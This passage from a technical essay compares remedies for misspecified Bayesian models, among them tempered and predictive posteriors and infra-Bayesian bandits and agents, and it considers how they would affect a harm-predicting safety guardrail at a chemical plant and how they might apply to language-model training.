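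All four methods did well when the misspecification was mild. But when the noise in a linear regression varied strongly with one of the features, only Syring and Martin's method produced intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time. The choice of method had little effect on the accuracy of the point estimates, since the learning rate mainly changes the posterior's width and not its center.

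That limitation mattered in a medical example, which sought to find how large a measured improvement must be before patients tend to say that a treatment helped. The model assumed the wrong shape for the curve relating improvement to patients' answers, so its estimate of this threshold was biased. All four methods gave poor intervals when the misspecification was more than mild. Even when it was mild, the intervals became less reliable with more data because they narrowed around the wrong value.

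Wu and Martin then dropped the curve and scored each possible threshold by how often it misclassified patients' answers. With this score as the loss, Syring and Martin's method produced intervals that contained the correct threshold about 95% of the time at every sample size tested.

### Changing the loss

As the medical example shows, L(m) doesn't have to be a log loss. With another loss, the posterior normally concentrates on the model with the lowest expected value of that loss. In the valve example, where the true chance of failure is 0.555, a posterior based on squared error would concentrate on the 0.8 model that the engineer prefers, not the 0.3 model.

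A new loss also needs a suitable learning rate. Doubling the loss doesn't change which model is best, but it doubles the influence of the data relative to the prior. Jewson warns that an arbitrary loss isn't guaranteed to produce meaningful uncertainty. Changing the loss can also leave false confidence in place. The 0.3 and 0.7 coins are tied in squared error as well as log loss, and with a learning rate of 1, the squared-error posterior puts more than 99% of its probability on one of them in about 91% of runs of 10,000 tosses.

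Many of the losses in Jewson's survey are designed to be less sensitive to outliers than log loss. One alternative replaces −ln m(x) with −m(x)^β / β plus a term that doesn't depend on x, where β is a small positive number. An observation for which m(x) is near zero then contributes almost nothing beyond that term.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the outliers are. Suppose 95% of a pressure sensor's readings follow a bell curve with center 0 and variance 1, and the other 5% are all equal to 20. The bell curve that best fits these readings by log loss has center 1 and variance 20, and it gives a reading above 10 a probability of about 2%. With β = 0.5, the best fit has a center near 0 and a variance near 1, so it gives such a reading almost no probability. This fit is much better if the readings of 20 are recording errors, but if they are real surges in pressure, it nearly rules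 out something that happens in 5% of readings.

### Scoring the averaged prediction

Neither a learning rate nor a changed loss accounts for how well the models predict together, because Σ q(m) · L(m) averages the losses of separate models. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose scoring the averaged prediction instead. With log loss and independent observations, their posterior minimizes

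−η Σ ln( Σ q(m) · m(xᵢ) ) + KL(q, w),

where the outer sum covers the observations and the inner sum covers the models.

This solves the two-coin problem. The weighted average of the 0.3 and 0.7 coins fits best when it equals the observed share of heads. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, that share is between 49% and 51% in about 95% of runs, so each coin's weight is between about 47% and 53%. With more tosses, the weights get closer to equal. If the biases are 0.3 and 0.8, the weights approach the correct 60% and 40% despite the equal prior. For the valve, the average approaches the true failure probability of 0.555, so we don't need to choose between two wrong models.

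McLatchie and colleagues interpret the weights as the share of the data that each model describes best, rather than as belief that a model is true. They prove that, for independent data and under some technical conditions, the predictions approach those of the best possible average of models. If one model is true, the posterior still concentrates on it, much as the standard posterior does.

The predictions are calibrated in the long run if some average of the models equals the truth, but otherwise they generally aren't. If the true coin has a bias of 0.9, the best average of the 0.3 and 0.7 coins is the 0.7 coin alone, and the posterior concentrates on it. If heads and tails alternate, the predictor still gives heads a probability of about one half on every toss.

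McLatchie and colleagues also tested the method on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, using their colors and brightness to predict redshift, a measure of how much their light has stretched. At levels above 90%, standard Bayesian prediction intervals contained the true redshift less often than stated, while the new posterior's intervals were much closer to the stated rate.

Shen, Knoblauch and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD*, developed a version for deterministic scientific models, such as differential equations. It compares the distribution of simulated data with that of the real data, using a measure that outliers barely affect. In a case study of signaling inside cells, standard and generalized Bayesian methods gave overconfident predictions of a drug's effect because their posteriors concentrated on one parameter setting of a wrong model. The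 new method keeps a mixture of settings however much data arrive. Each setting describes a mechanism, so the mixture can predict the effects of interventions, but weights chosen to fit past data may not be right for a new drug.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. There is no simple rule for updating the weights when a new observation arrives, and the usual sampling methods don't work because the posterior has no explicit formula. McLatchie and colleagues describe simple implementations of their original algorithm as infeasible for models with many parameters. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) offers an approximation that standard samplers can handle. It keeps m copies of the model's parameters and scores the average of their predictions. The extra prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, but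 each copy adds computation.

### Sets of distributions as hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators since 2020, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. Each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions instead of a single one. Under a given hypothesis, the agent rates each action by its lowest expected reward over the distributions in the set, then takes the action with the highest rating.

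For example, a hypothesis might be that the chance of heads on each toss is between 0.3 and 0.7 and may change from toss to toss. A fair coin fits this hypothesis. Suppose a bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar on heads. With a fair coin, a standard predictor that has become sure the chance of heads is 0.7 expects to gain 10 cents per bet but loses 10 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent with this hypothesis declines the bet, because in the worst case it would lose 30 cents on average. It would also decline at a price of 40 cents, even though it would gain 10 cents on average with the fair coin.

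One motivation for partial hypotheses is that an agent's environment may contain other agents as complex as itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who try to learn each other's strategies from the same class of candidates. A strategy that learns to play well against the whole class may not belong to the class. If Bob uses such a strategy, none of Alice's hypotheses is correct. A partial hypothesis such as "Bob plays rock at least a third of the time" can still be true, because it doesn't have to describe everything Bob does.

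The main guarantees concern bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In each round, an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from the set that the true hypothesis allows for the chosen option. Let V* be the best worst-case reward per round available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. The regret after T rounds is

T · V* − expected total reward.

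Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that, for a large class of these problems, a learner can keep regret to roughly order √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. The result still requires the truth to lie in one of the sets, but a set is much easier to get right than an exact distribution.

Wider sets weaken the guarantee. When the bet costs 40 cents, V* is zero, so an agent that always declines has no regret even though it gives up 10 cents per toss. A hypothesis that allowed every possible outcome would certainly be true, but it would guarantee only the lowest possible reward.

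Learning can also require a lot of computation. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen option to the average outcome. They also showed that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so they have no efficient algorithm unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

The guarantee also doesn't make learning safe. Kosoy and Pathak's introductory algorithm starts with a narrow guess about what the adversary can do and widens it when outcomes fall outside it, so it tries unfamiliar options and assumes they will turn out well until something unexpected happens. That may be acceptable for bets of a few cents, but at the chemical plant the unexpected outcome could be a burst pipe. Low average regret over many rounds is of little use if one mistake is irreversible.

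In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps a record of the reward it would have expected from them. Without that record, the worst case after an observation could differ from the one it originally planned for, and the agent might abandon a plan that was still good.

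They tested the agent on small problems in which actions have no lasting effect on the environment. Its worst-case regret was lower than standard agents' when part of the environment had no known probabilities. It also did well on Newcomb's problem, in which one box holds a million dollars only if an accurate predictor expects the agent to leave behind a second box holding a thousand dollars. The agent took only the first box, which earns more on average. This result is relevant to predictors whose outputs change their own data, because the contents of the first box depend on the agent's policy.

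### Keeping warnings that the data do not support

The repairs differ in how they treat a theory that predicts a hazard but fits the data slightly worse than its rivals (a "warning" in the table).

| Repair | False confidence | Wrong target | Hazards that the data do not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate | Delays it, and can correct intervals | Same target, sometimes reached sooner | Loses the warning later |
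| Coarsened posterior | Limits it permanently | Same target | Can keep the warning |
| Changed loss | Often remains | Fixed if the loss suits the task | May discard rare evidence |
| Predictive posterior | Removed if an average of models is true | Best average for prediction | Keeps the warning only if it helps predict the data |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Avoided if a set contains the truth | Best guaranteed reward | Helps only if a set allows for the hazard |

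At the chemical plant, theory B includes corrosion but fits the sensor readings worse than theory A by 0.03 nats per observation. With a cutoff of one in a million, a fixed learning rate of 0.1 only delays B's removal from the guardrail's list from about 460 observations to about 4,600.

With a coarsened posterior and c = 100, A's expected advantage never exceeds 3 nats, so B typically keeps about 5% of the posterior weight no matter how much data arrives. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail for independent data would then select B and give a 40% risk of a burst pipe instead of 0.01%.

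With this protection, the guardrail may also block many harmless actions, because every other theory that predicts harm and fits nearly as well keeps some weight too. An agent that asks for help when its theories disagree might make better use of these predictions of harm.

With enough data, a predictive posterior keeps B if the ratio of B's probability to A's averages more than 1 over real readings. This can happen if B gives a few readings much higher probability than A does, even though B's log loss is higher overall. But the test depends only on the sensor readings, so B can fail it no matter how well it predicts burst pipes. If no hypothesis allows for corrosion, none of these methods can add one that does.

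### Use with language models

The experiments with these repairs used regressions, scientific datasets and small decision problems, not large language models. The closest work on language models may be Cordero-Encinar and colleagues' study of training on conflicting examples.

The formula for generalized Bayes also appears in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the inverse of the penalty's strength acts as the learning rate. But there it weights possible outputs rather than hypotheses about the world, so the penalty does not repair misspecification.

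In pretraining, a learning rate of this kind would do little, because multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change which network minimizes it. SafeBayes would require computing a posterior over networks for every candidate rate, and recomputing it repeatedly while going through the data. The best rate may not even be below 1. Researchers have often found that Bayesian neural networks predict better with rates above 1, and McLatchie and colleagues' 2024 theorem about learning rates doesn't cover such networks.

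Developers could change the loss more easily than they could use a predictive posterior, since the same training methods would work with many other losses. However, a loss that ignores outliers might also teach a network to ignore rare but important text. A predictive posterior would require training several networks so that their average predicts well, then running all of them for each answer. With ten copies of a frontier model, every answer would cost about ten times as much.
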